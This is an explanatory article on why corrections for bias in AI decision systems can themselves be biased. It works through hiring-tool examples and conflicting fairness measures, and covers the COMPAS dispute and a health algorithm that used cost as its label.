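# Why attempts to correct bias in AI systems can themselves be biased

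## What does correcting bias in an AI system involve?

Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, bail or a benefit. Most of these systems learn from records of past cases, and if those records reflect prejudice or inequality, the resulting model usually does too. Bias mitigation is any change that developers make to a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured bias. Computer scientists began to publish regularly on the subject in 2008, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, though specialists in educational testing had developed similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s.

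Critics object that the corrections can be biased themselves, pointing to the choices people make while building and correcting a system.

### A hiring tool from start to finish

Take a tool that screens job applications. It gives each applicant a score, and the firm interviews everyone above a cutoff.

No database records who is a "good employee", so a firm building a hiring tool has to choose something measurable for it to predict instead, called the target variable. If the firm chooses performance reviews, the tool's predictions will reflect any prejudice in how managers review their staff. The number of sales closed can also be biased, even though it looks more objective, because customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others, and some staff may be working in a hostile office. Barocas and colleagues regard the choice of target as especially critical because a biased target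 guarantees biased predictions of what the firm cared about, while a flaw elsewhere in the data does not.

Then the firm collects examples. It knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss this as the "selective labels problem", in which past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. The firm also chooses which years and offices to include. If it seldom hired women, the data will contain few examples of women who did well.

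Training adjusts a model to minimize a weighted total of its errors. Someone has to decide how much weight each kind of error gets, because the data can't settle that. If advancing a poor applicant is as bad as missing a good one, the best rule advances everyone whose estimated chance of being good is above one half. A firm that thinks a bad hire is three times as bad as a missed good one should set the bar at three quarters, where the expected harms of the two mistakes (¼ × 3 and ¾ × 1) are equal.

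The next step is to test the tool on cases held back from training. The tester picks a measure of success and decides whether to break it down by group. Suppose the tool gets 50 of 1,000 applicants wrong, an error rate of 5%. If 30 of those errors are among the 900 applicants in one group and 20 are among the other 100, the groups' error rates are about 3% and 20%. A tester who looks only at the overall rate will miss this difference.

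Finally, people use the tool. A recruiter may read the score as a measure of ability when it actually predicts what managers write in reviews. The company's head office may introduce the tool in a country where careers follow different patterns. Records of the people it helps to hire also become training data for the following year.

### Two senses of "bias"

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. For statistical bias, the standard is something like the true value in a population. A tool that scores everyone half a point too high is statistically biased, but it doesn't treat anyone worse than anyone else. For moral bias, the standard is a norm about how to treat people. A tool that marks applicants down for being women violates that norm even if its predictions are accurate.

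The same tool can meet one standard and fail the other. If managers at the firm underrate women, a model that predicts their reviews perfectly has no statistical bias relative to the reviews but a serious moral bias. People often use a statistical gap as evidence of a moral wrong, which Danks and London consider reasonable but incomplete. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, but whether either difference is an injustice depends on a moral baseline and on how the gap arose.

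They also describe cases in which no available option is unbiased by every standard. Suppose gender correlates with a trait that predicts job performance, and that an employer could use this trait without objection, but nobody can measure it. Using gender instead breaks a moral norm, while leaving it out makes the predictions deviate from the statistics. Danks and London do not claim to know the right answer. They argue that "unbiased" no longer describes a goal a designer could aim for, and that an accusation of bias without a stated standard is uninformative.

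Even so, researchers often leave out the standard. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from four leading venues over ten years and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one.

### Groups, proxies and the four kinds of outcome

Developers look for unfair treatment by comparing groups that differ in a protected attribute, which is a trait such as sex, race, age or disability on which the law or the designers forbid unfair treatment. Deleting that attribute from the data rarely works, because other features act as proxies, meaning they correlate with it closely enough to stand in for it. For example, US zip codes correlate with race, and the age at which someone started programming correlates with gender.

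Barocas and colleagues show in the chapter *Classification* that many weak proxies can together identify a person's group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and their averages on each of a set of independent, normally distributed features differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. One such feature identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, a hundred together reach 84%, and four hundred reach 98%. A browsing history or a long CV can easily contain that many. The developer can't simply delete every proxy, because many are relevant to the job. Years of programming experience, for example, reflect gender stereotypes but also help an employer judge who can program.

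Comparing groups then means counting outcomes. A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes, and a table of their counts is called a confusion matrix. The counts below are invented, for two groups of 100 applicants each, and "qualified" means that the person actually has the trait the tool predicts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, advanced (true positive) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negative) | 10 | 4 |
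| Unqualified, advanced (false positive) | 10 | 16 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negative) | 40 | 64 |

The base rate is the share of a group that is actually qualified, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool advances, which is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 in A and 16 of 20 in B). The false positive rate is the share of *unqualified* people whom the tool advances, which is 20% in both groups (10 of 50 in A and 16 of 80 in B).

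Other ratios from the same counts are unequal. Wrongly advanced people make up 10% of everyone in A and 16% of everyone in B. This is the false positive share, which is easy to confuse with the false positive rate. Of the people advanced, 20% in A and 50% in B were advanced wrongly (the false discovery rate). The tool also advances 50 people from A but only 32 from B. Each of these figures has defenders who think it is the one to equalize, and these demands generally conflict when base rates differ.

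Which error harms the applicant depends on which outcome counts as "positive". In hiring, a false negative denies someone an opportunity, but in a model that flags likely loan defaulters, a false positive does the harm. Barocas and colleagues note that this reversal often causes confusion.

### Intervening before, during and after training

*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) surveys 33 methods and sorts them by the stage at which the developer steps in.

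Before training, the developer can change the data. Reweighting, which the city of Amsterdam tried on a model for checking welfare applications, gives some examples more influence and others less. Suppose the 200 people in the table were past employees, and that 50 in group A and 20 in group B had good reviews. The overall rate is 70 out of 200, or 35%, so if good reviews were unrelated to group, each group would have 35. The developer therefore weights each well-reviewed person in B by 35/20, or 1.75, and each one in A by 35/50, or 0.7, and adjusts the weights of poorly reviewed people in the opposite direction. In the weighted training data, both groups have a 35% rate of good reviews. Other methods go further and relabel some of the people near the borderline.

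During training, the developer can change what the model minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A fairness penalty makes it

prediction error + λ × (gap in error rates between groups),

where λ is a number the developer picks. At zero the penalty vanishes; at a large value the model will give up a good deal of accuracy to close the gap. Waller and colleagues describe one method of this type that almost eliminated the gap on a set of criminal-justice records, with a small loss of accuracy.

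After training, the developer can adjust the model's decisions without changing the model, most simply by setting a different cutoff for each group. Lowering the cutoff for group B until 50 of its applicants advance would equalize the selection rates in the table.

The choice of stage is partly practical. Adjusting cutoffs works without retraining, even on a model bought from someone else. Adding a penalty during training requires access to the data and the training process, but it can give the most accurate model for a given level of fairness. Separate cutoffs also draw the most obvious objection, that they openly hold people to different standards based on their group. The other methods are less conspicuous, but Fazelpour and Danks point out that they often require data on group membership as well.

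Correcting bias is more complicated in language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the model to follow instructions and behave as intended, typically by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. A developer who wants less stereotyping can build that into the examples and ratings. An employer who then uses the model to rank CVs has never chosen a target variable or seen the training data, and relies on a correction that someone else designed, probably with other uses in mind.

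### The argument, in three claims

The case that corrections can themselves be biased is really three claims, which people tend to run together:

1. A correction reaches only the biases that someone has looked for.
2. A correction rests on assumptions about the data and the groups.
3. People measure a correction's success by a definition of fairness that others may reasonably reject.

A bias correction addresses only the attributes it is designed to address, so reweighting data by sex does nothing about disability. Most of the methods that Waller and colleagues survey handle a single attribute with two values. Researchers also study some attributes much more than others. Of the papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review, 79.9% dealt with gender, 30.2% with race or ethnicity, 20.6% with age, 19.1% with religion and 13.2% with nationality.

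Even a developer who had looked everywhere for bias would have to make assumptions to correct it. The reweighting above treats the gap in reviews as something to remove, which makes sense if managers were prejudiced. But if the reviews were accurate and group B had received worse training on the job, reweighting hides a real difference and leaves its cause in place. The developer cannot tell from the counts alone which of these is true.

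The claim about fairness would hold even with perfect data. Fazelpour and Danks expect well-informed, well-meaning people to disagree about which values an algorithm should serve, and think this disagreement is a bigger problem for algorithms than in ordinary politics. People with different values can often support the same policy, but different values almost always give a model a different objective to optimize, and so produce a different model. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophical paper directed against egalitarian accounts of algorithmic bias, raises the same worry by arguing that calling an algorithm biased, in a policy setting, means making moral demands on other people in the name of a conception they may not share.

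### Biased, or only incomplete?

Every correction is biased if "bias" just means deviation from a standard. Fazelpour and Danks observe that the standard methods all introduce a statistical bias to reduce a moral one, and Danks and London see nothing wrong with that, since one deviation can cancel another. The claim that corrections can be biased is therefore interesting only if "biased" means something narrower. Almost every correction leaves some errors behind, which makes it incomplete but not necessarily biased. It is biased in the narrower sense when the errors that remain, or the new ones it creates, follow a pattern set by the corrector's own choices.

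Suppose the hiring tool rejects 20 of every 100 qualified women and 10 of every 100 qualified men. A correction that lowers the figure for women to 15, with those rejections spread evenly among them, is incomplete. A different correction lowers it to 10, the same as for men, but 8 of those 10 rejected women are over fifty, although only 20 of every 100 qualified women are over fifty. The tool also rejected 8 women over fifty before this correction, so only younger women benefited, because the developer compared men with women and never looked at age.

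An auditor needs enough cases to distinguish a pattern like that from chance. If rejections had nothing to do with age, 8 or more out of 10 would be of older women less than once in ten thousand times. With only two rejections, both would be of older women about once in 26 times, and an auditor who checks dozens of subgroups will find several such coincidences. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard fairness measures frequently flag differences in small subgroups that are essentially noise.

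New errors can also be systematic. If the developer lowers the cutoff for women and raises it for men by too much, the tool may overcorrect and reject qualified men more often than qualified women.

A correction that is biased in this sense can still be worth making. In the example with the older women, ten qualified women in every hundred get an interview that the uncorrected tool would have denied them.

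## Why do fairness measures conflict, and what does each one value?

Anyone who reports that a correction worked is using some measure of fairness. Researchers have proposed dozens, and the four below come up in most disputes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines them formally for tools that predict reoffending, but they also apply to hiring or lending. In the table, D = 1 means that the tool predicts a person has a given trait, and Y = 1 means that the person actually has it.

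| Measure | What must be the same in each group | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of people with a positive prediction | P(D = 1) |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | P(D = 1 given Y = 1) and P(D = 1 given Y = 0) |
| Predictive parity | Share of positive predictions that are right | P(Y = 1 given D = 1) |
| Calibration | Share of people with the trait, at each score s | P(Y = 1 given score s) |

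Equalized odds measures how the tool classifies people with a given actual outcome, while predictive parity and calibration measure how often people with a given classification or score turn out to have that outcome.

Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a firm interviews everyone who scores 0.6 or 0.9, and the scores are accurate in both groups. If 30 of the 40 people it interviews from group A scored 0.9, about 83% of the 40 will be qualified. If only 10 of the 40 from group B scored 0.9, about 68% will be qualified. Some authors use a stricter form of calibration, in which the score must equal the actual frequency, so 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the trait.

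The hiring tool in the earlier table satisfied equalized odds but failed both statistical parity and predictive parity.

### Why the measures can't all hold

Chouldechova proved that predictive parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. The proof is bookkeeping on the four kinds of outcome. Call the base rate p, the true positive rate TPR, and the share of positive predictions that are right PPV (for "positive predictive value"). In a group of N people, pN have the trait, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 80% means one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the trait gives the false positive rate:

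FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the tool has a PPV and a TPR of 80% in two groups of 100 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other 20%.

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%

The tool wrongly advances 10 of the 50 unqualified applicants in A (20%) and 4 of the 80 in B (5%). The tool in the earlier table wrongly advanced 16 in B, which made the error rates equal but the predictions unequally reliable. With 4, the predictions are equally reliable but the error rates are unequal, and no number in between satisfies both measures. If the same figures came from a tool that flags people for detention, harmless people in A would go to jail at four times the rate of harmless people in B.

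Under the formula, the conflict disappears in two cases. Either the groups have equal base rates, or the tool makes no false positives, so PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero for every group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for risk scores. They required calibration in the strict sense and two "balance" conditions. The first balance condition is that people who have the trait get the same average score in both groups, and the second is that people who don't have the trait also get the same average score in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

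A short version of the argument needs only averages. Suppose that, in both groups, people with the trait score x on average and people without it score y. Strict calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). Two groups with different base rates can share x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, so everyone with the trait scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

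When groups have equal base rates, the fairness measures can be satisfied together, but the method that always works is to give everyone the same score, which is useless for making decisions. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores to people, whether by a computer or a panel of human experts.

### The dispute over COMPAS

These proofs came out of an argument about COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool that US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and it does not ask about race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Among those who did, it had labeled white defendants low-risk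 more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica was using the wrong measure. A high-risk label was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. Other researchers found that it was also well calibrated.

Chouldechova reanalyzed 6,150 of the Broward County cases and confirmed both sides' figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity when "high risk" meant a score above 4 or above any higher cutoff. Its error rates were unequal at every cutoff. The gap was still significant at a cutoff of 7, which is higher than the one ProPublica used and some critics had called too low.

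In these records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. At those base rates, the formula shows that a tool with the same PPV and TPR for both groups would wrongly flag Black defendants about 1.6 times as often as white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe could not have closed the gap by adjusting the cutoff without giving up predictive parity.

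So both sides were right by their own measure, and more data of the same kind would not have helped them agree. The denominators of these measures are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait. That share is the false discovery rate, which COMPAS did roughly equalize.

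### How much of the conflict survives in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, which few people who use these tools need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. Kleinberg and his co-authors had already proved that a score that *nearly* meets their conditions must *nearly* fit one of the two exceptions. Bell and colleagues found that this often still leaves a lot of room for approximate equality.

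The formula shows why. With base rates of 50% and 40% and a TPR of 80% in both groups, a PPV of 80% in the first group and 77% in the second gives false positive rates of 20% and 16%, so predictive parity and equalized odds both hold to within five points. With base rates of 50% and 20%, they can't both hold that closely. If the first group's rates stay the same and the second group's differ by the full five points allowed (a PPV of 75% and a TPR of 85%), the false positive rates are still 13 points apart.

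Using five real datasets, Bell and colleagues found many models that met three fairness measures at once within a small margin, even when base rates differed moderately. Meeting all three was often easier when the decision-maker had few places to fill. They also cite earlier work by Rodolfa and co-authors, who equalized false negative rates in four public-policy problems without making positive predictions less reliable.

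A tolerance set in percentage points can allow a large ratio between groups' error rates. False positive rates of 2% and 0.5% are 1.5 points apart, but people in the first group are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. ProPublica's complaint was about a ratio, so a tool that flags few people can meet a tolerance in points and still be open to the same complaint.

Better prediction also narrows the conflict. If PPV and TPR rise from 80% to 95% in the worked example, the false positive rates fall from 20% and 5% to 5% and about 1%. But some trade-off remains at any given level of predictability. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) finds that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best compromise between fairness and the decision-maker's goals is to set a separate cutoff for each group on people's probability of success. How good that compromise can be depends on the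 population, on what the decision-maker and the people affected stand to gain or lose, and on the chosen measure, but not on whether the developer intervenes before, during or after training. Under some measures, the best compromise even selects people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one.

### Can the records be taken at face value?

Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace part of the disagreement to an assumption about data. A court cares about whether someone reoffends, but it only observes arrests. One view, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the records match reality. The opposing view, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not really differ, and that any difference in the records comes from how society treats people or records what they do. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*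 (2018) notes that the true trait usually can't be measured, so anyone reasoning about it has to make assumptions.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 24 of the 30 in one group and 12 of the 30 in the other. Someone who trusts the arrest records will expect a fair tool to flag more people in the first group, while someone who knows the real rates will want statistical parity. The other three measures don't correct for the difference in policing, because in practice developers compute them from recorded outcomes. A tool can satisfy any of them and still pass that difference on.

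Friedler and colleagues conclude that no correction is neutral between the two views. If the records are accurate, forcing the groups' results closer together means treating people with the same record differently, which is unfair to some of them, but if the records are distorted, treating people with the same record alike discriminates.

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) adds that the cause of a difference matters too. It argues that equal calibration reflects the view that differences in base rates come from personal choices or another morally harmless source. Someone who thinks the differences are real but result from injustice might accept the data as accurate and still reject calibration as the goal. The paper concludes that developers cannot avoid contestable factual and moral assumptions, but can choose a measure that fits those assumptions once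 they are clear.

### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends ProPublica's kind of comparison, with reservations. Hellman argues that predictive parity is about what to believe, while fairness is usually about how people are treated. If a positive result on a medical test is right 75% of the time in every group, a doctor knows how much to trust it without knowing the patient's group. But a test can be equally believable for two groups while treating them very differently, which Hellman illustrates with an imaginary exam.

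| | Prepared women | Unprepared women | Prepared men | Unprepared men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 60 | 20 | 16 | 5 |
| Grade C | 6 | 14 | 22 | 57 |

Among students who get an A, 75% of the women and 76% of the men are prepared. Among those who get a C, 70% of the women and 72% of the men are unprepared. The exam therefore nearly satisfies predictive parity, but 91% of the prepared women get an A, compared with 42% of the prepared men.

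Hellman recommends measuring the *ratio* of false positives to false negatives. Any rule for acting on uncertain evidence strikes a balance between these two errors. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts traditionally prefer to let ten guilty people go free rather than convict one innocent person. If a court used the ten-to-one standard for white defendants and a laxer one for Black defendants, that would clearly be discrimination. With COMPAS, false positives outnumbered false negatives for Black defendants, and the reverse was true for white defendants, so the tool appeared to be doing something similar.

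Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading, because error rates also depend on who is in each group. This is the main argument against requiring equal error rates in Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Suppose everyone's risk of violence is either 60% or 10%, and a judge detains everyone whose risk is at least 50%. In group A, 50 of 100 people have a 60% risk, and in group B, 20 of 100 do. The judge wrongly detains 20 of the 65 harmless people in A (31%) and 8 of the 80 in B (10%), despite applying the same rule to everyone. To raise B's rate to match A's, the judge would have to detain about 18 more people from B whose risk is only 10%. This makes B worse off and helps no one in A, except perhaps through a small gain in public safety. Lowering A's rate instead would mean releasing people the judge considers dangerous.

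The choice of cutoff in a decision rule affects people near it, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it. A rule can therefore treat two groups equally at the cutoff and still produce different error rates for them, or treat them unequally there and produce the same rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further, arguing that equality of false positive rates does not track fairness at all. Hellman takes the more moderate view that a difference in error ratios is not itself unfair, but between groups with a history of mistreatment it gives an extra reason to check the data and ask where the difference in base rates came from. Even accurate data can perpetuate an old injustice. If people who suffered abuse as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts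 the abuse against them makes no factual mistake, but it uses a wrong done to them as grounds for another burden. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice", and the judge's even-handed 50% rule does nothing to prevent it.

### One cutoff for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel would replace parity rules with the most accurate possible estimate of each person's risk and the same cutoff for everyone. This can mean using protected attributes. Women reoffend violently less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a gender-neutral score overstates women's risk. Wisconsin adopted gender-specific tools for this reason. Hellman disagrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel about what error rates show but agrees that using protected attributes can help. Letting an algorithm use race to determine which other facts are predictive could make it both more accurate and fairer, Hellman argues, and US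 law forbids this less clearly than many developers think.

They also warn against relying on calibration. A bank that wants to avoid lending to a minority group could score applicants by neighborhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If default rates within each neighborhood are similar across groups, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy people who live in neighborhoods with high default rates. A bank that carelessly failed to collect income data would do the same harm, and an auditor who checked only for calibration would pass both banks.

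A single cutoff also reflects value judgments, because whoever sets it normally weighs the costs to the institution making the decision. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic fairness encode the institution's interests, since they define bias as a departure from profit maximization. Kasy would look at how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions to the single cutoff. A bank might use different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because all its students benefit from a diverse class. They think these goals have to be argued for directly, and that error-rate parity is a poor way to reach them.

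### Hedden's coins

The impossibility theorems seem less troubling if most of the measures were never requirements of fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that ten of eleven measures are not requirements. Hedden describes a prediction that is obviously fair and then checks which measures it violates.

Each person in a population gets a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose the coins land heads as often as their labels imply and happen to be distributed between the rooms as follows.

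| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and Hedden shows that it also fails six other measures. It fails them even though the base rates are equal, which is one of the two conditions that were supposed to remove the conflict. The cause is again infra-marginality, because room A is full of clear cases and room B is full of close calls. The algorithm satisfies only calibration. Since it treats nobody worse because of their room, Hedden concludes that none of the other measures can be *necessary* for fairness.

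Calibration is the only measure that Hedden's argument does not rule out. The positive case for it is brief: if the same score meant different things in different groups, people would be treated differently because of their group. But Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. Violating the other measures can still be evidence of unfairness, and a fair prediction can feed into an unfair decision. In that case, the better remedy may lie outside the algorithm, for example in different cutoffs or in social policy.

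An obvious objection is that people aren't coins, but Hedden answers that one counterexample, however unrealistic, is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a joint paper with three colleagues that disputes this. They argue that predictions come in morally distinct types that need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chances, whereas a reoffending score is based on how *other* people with similar histories behaved, and a defendant may well object to being judged by them. If that difference matters morally, a fairness measure could be unnecessary for coins but necessary for defendants.

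Other critics question calibration itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an objection by the philosopher Hu, who points out that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose half the men and half the women with a score of 0.5 reoffend, so the score is calibrated by sex. If 40 of the 50 younger women with that score reoffend but only 10 of the 50 older women do, the score means very different things for the two groups. Calibration across every possible grouping would require perfect prediction, so Hu denies that calibration guarantees a score means the same thing for everyone. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't even necessary, since nobody ordinarily calls a hiring process biased just because it isn't calibrated, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should face a different standard.

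Some philosophers start from a different idea of fairness. In the encyclopedia's account, Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference in error ratios as prima facie evidence that the care was unequal. Lazar and Stone think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could have improved it without unreasonably burdening others. Under this standard, calibrated scores would not excuse a developer who carelessly left a model less accurate for that group.

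Hedden's example does support the narrower claim that a gap in error rates alone doesn't justify an auditor in declaring a tool unfair. It is much weaker as a defense of any particular tool, because everyone in the example knows that the coins were dealt at random and that the labels are true. With COMPAS, critics want to investigate exactly whether the labels are true and how people came by their "coins".

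Almost all of these measures also assume that fairness means equality of something. Wilms and Heitz list alternatives from the theory of distributive justice: making the worst-off group as well off as possible, giving extra weight to gains for disadvantaged groups, or bringing every group up to a decent minimum. They also note that the usual measures count decisions, whereas people care about effects. A risky treatment helps a patient who has the disease and harms one who doesn't, so treating groups at equal rates can produce unequal results. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that this gap between decisions and effects undermines the whole debate, because the statistical properties of an algorithm have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people once an organization uses it.

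### Does disagreement make fairness subjective?

Disagreement about fairness does not by itself show that fairness is subjective. People also disagree about history and medicine without concluding that those are matters of taste. To show that fairness is subjective, one would need a further reason to think that no answer is better supported than another.

Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, describe fairness as a *contested* concept, using a term that the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956. People share a rough idea of a contested concept but argue, with reasons, about how to apply it. A subjective judgment, by contrast, only expresses the attitude of the person who makes it, like a dislike of coriander. The COMPAS dispute fits the description of a contested concept well. Both sides could appeal to the principle that like cases should be treated alike,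 but for ProPublica the like cases were people who behaved the same way afterwards, while for Northpointe they were people with the same score.

The right fairness measure also depends on the situation, even for someone whose values stay fixed. Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Hellman, following the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, notes that a higher false positive rate would matter much less if a high-risk label brought a defendant help instead of jail. Engineers tend to overlook this. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the human sciences. Nineteen of the engineering reviews defined fairness as a formal property of a system, while the human-science studies tied it to history, institutions and power. A developer who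 copies a measure from a hiring tool into a bail tool may be making a mistake, which would be impossible if fairness were only a matter of attitude.

Some papers come closer to relativism. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) describes fairness as continually constructed by societies, and *What Is Fairness?* (2022) observes that judgments of equal treatment vary widely with the norms people apply. Both descriptions seem accurate, but variation in norms doesn't show that all norms are equally good, just as a survey of which measure the public prefers wouldn't show which one is right.

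Hedden reports that researchers widely reject statistical parity as a general requirement, because a tool that predicted everyone's behavior perfectly would violate it whenever the groups' base rates differed. Part of the remaining dispute is about facts that are hard to establish, such as whether arrest records exaggerate the difference between two groups.

None of this proves that each case has one correct measure, since a subjectivist can say that people who agree about the coins merely share an attitude. But the argument that corrections can be biased requires only reasonable disagreement about fairness. Subjectivism would weaken that argument, because if calling something unfair merely expressed dislike, so would the complaint that a correction is unfair.

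People who decide without algorithms face the same conflict. A judge who relies on intuition also has a false positive rate for each group and also cannot equalize every measure, but nobody can rerun the judge on 6,150 old cases to find out which measures are unequal. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) offers a qualified defense of algorithms on this basis. It argues that building an algorithm forces people to specify what they want, which reveals trade-offs that human decisions leave hidden. This benefit depends on rules that make developers keep records and let outsiders examine them. ProPublica could test COMPAS because it had obtained thousands of scores and matched them with later outcomes. A city that builds a model to check welfare applications, as Amsterdam did, has to choose a measure before it can say whether a correction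 worked, whereas its caseworkers could keep balancing the two kinds of error without ever stating how.

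## What assumptions are built into the labels, groups and data?

Computing a fairness measure requires records, which usually give each person's group and a label, meaning whatever the developer treats as the true outcome. If the labels or groups are wrong, or the records leave out people who would change the result, a system can pass its fairness test and still treat groups unequally.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

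US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals rely on algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used tool's scores with how sick patients actually were, using insurance claims, diagnoses and lab results for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

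The tool used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, medical costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

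The bias came from using cost as the label. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suggested reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how much care Black patients needed, and a more accurate prediction would not have fixed this.

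To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a tool without this flaw. They compared white patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until patients near the cutoff were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used data on how sick each patient turned out to be, but a real tool has to predict this. The researchers therefore also trained three new models, each to predict a different label, on part of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

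| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. Doctors, who made the final enrollment decisions, had corrected very little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

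The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health and cost, keeping the same input data and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Even this label probably misses some illness, because a condition normally enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it.

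### Labels as measurements

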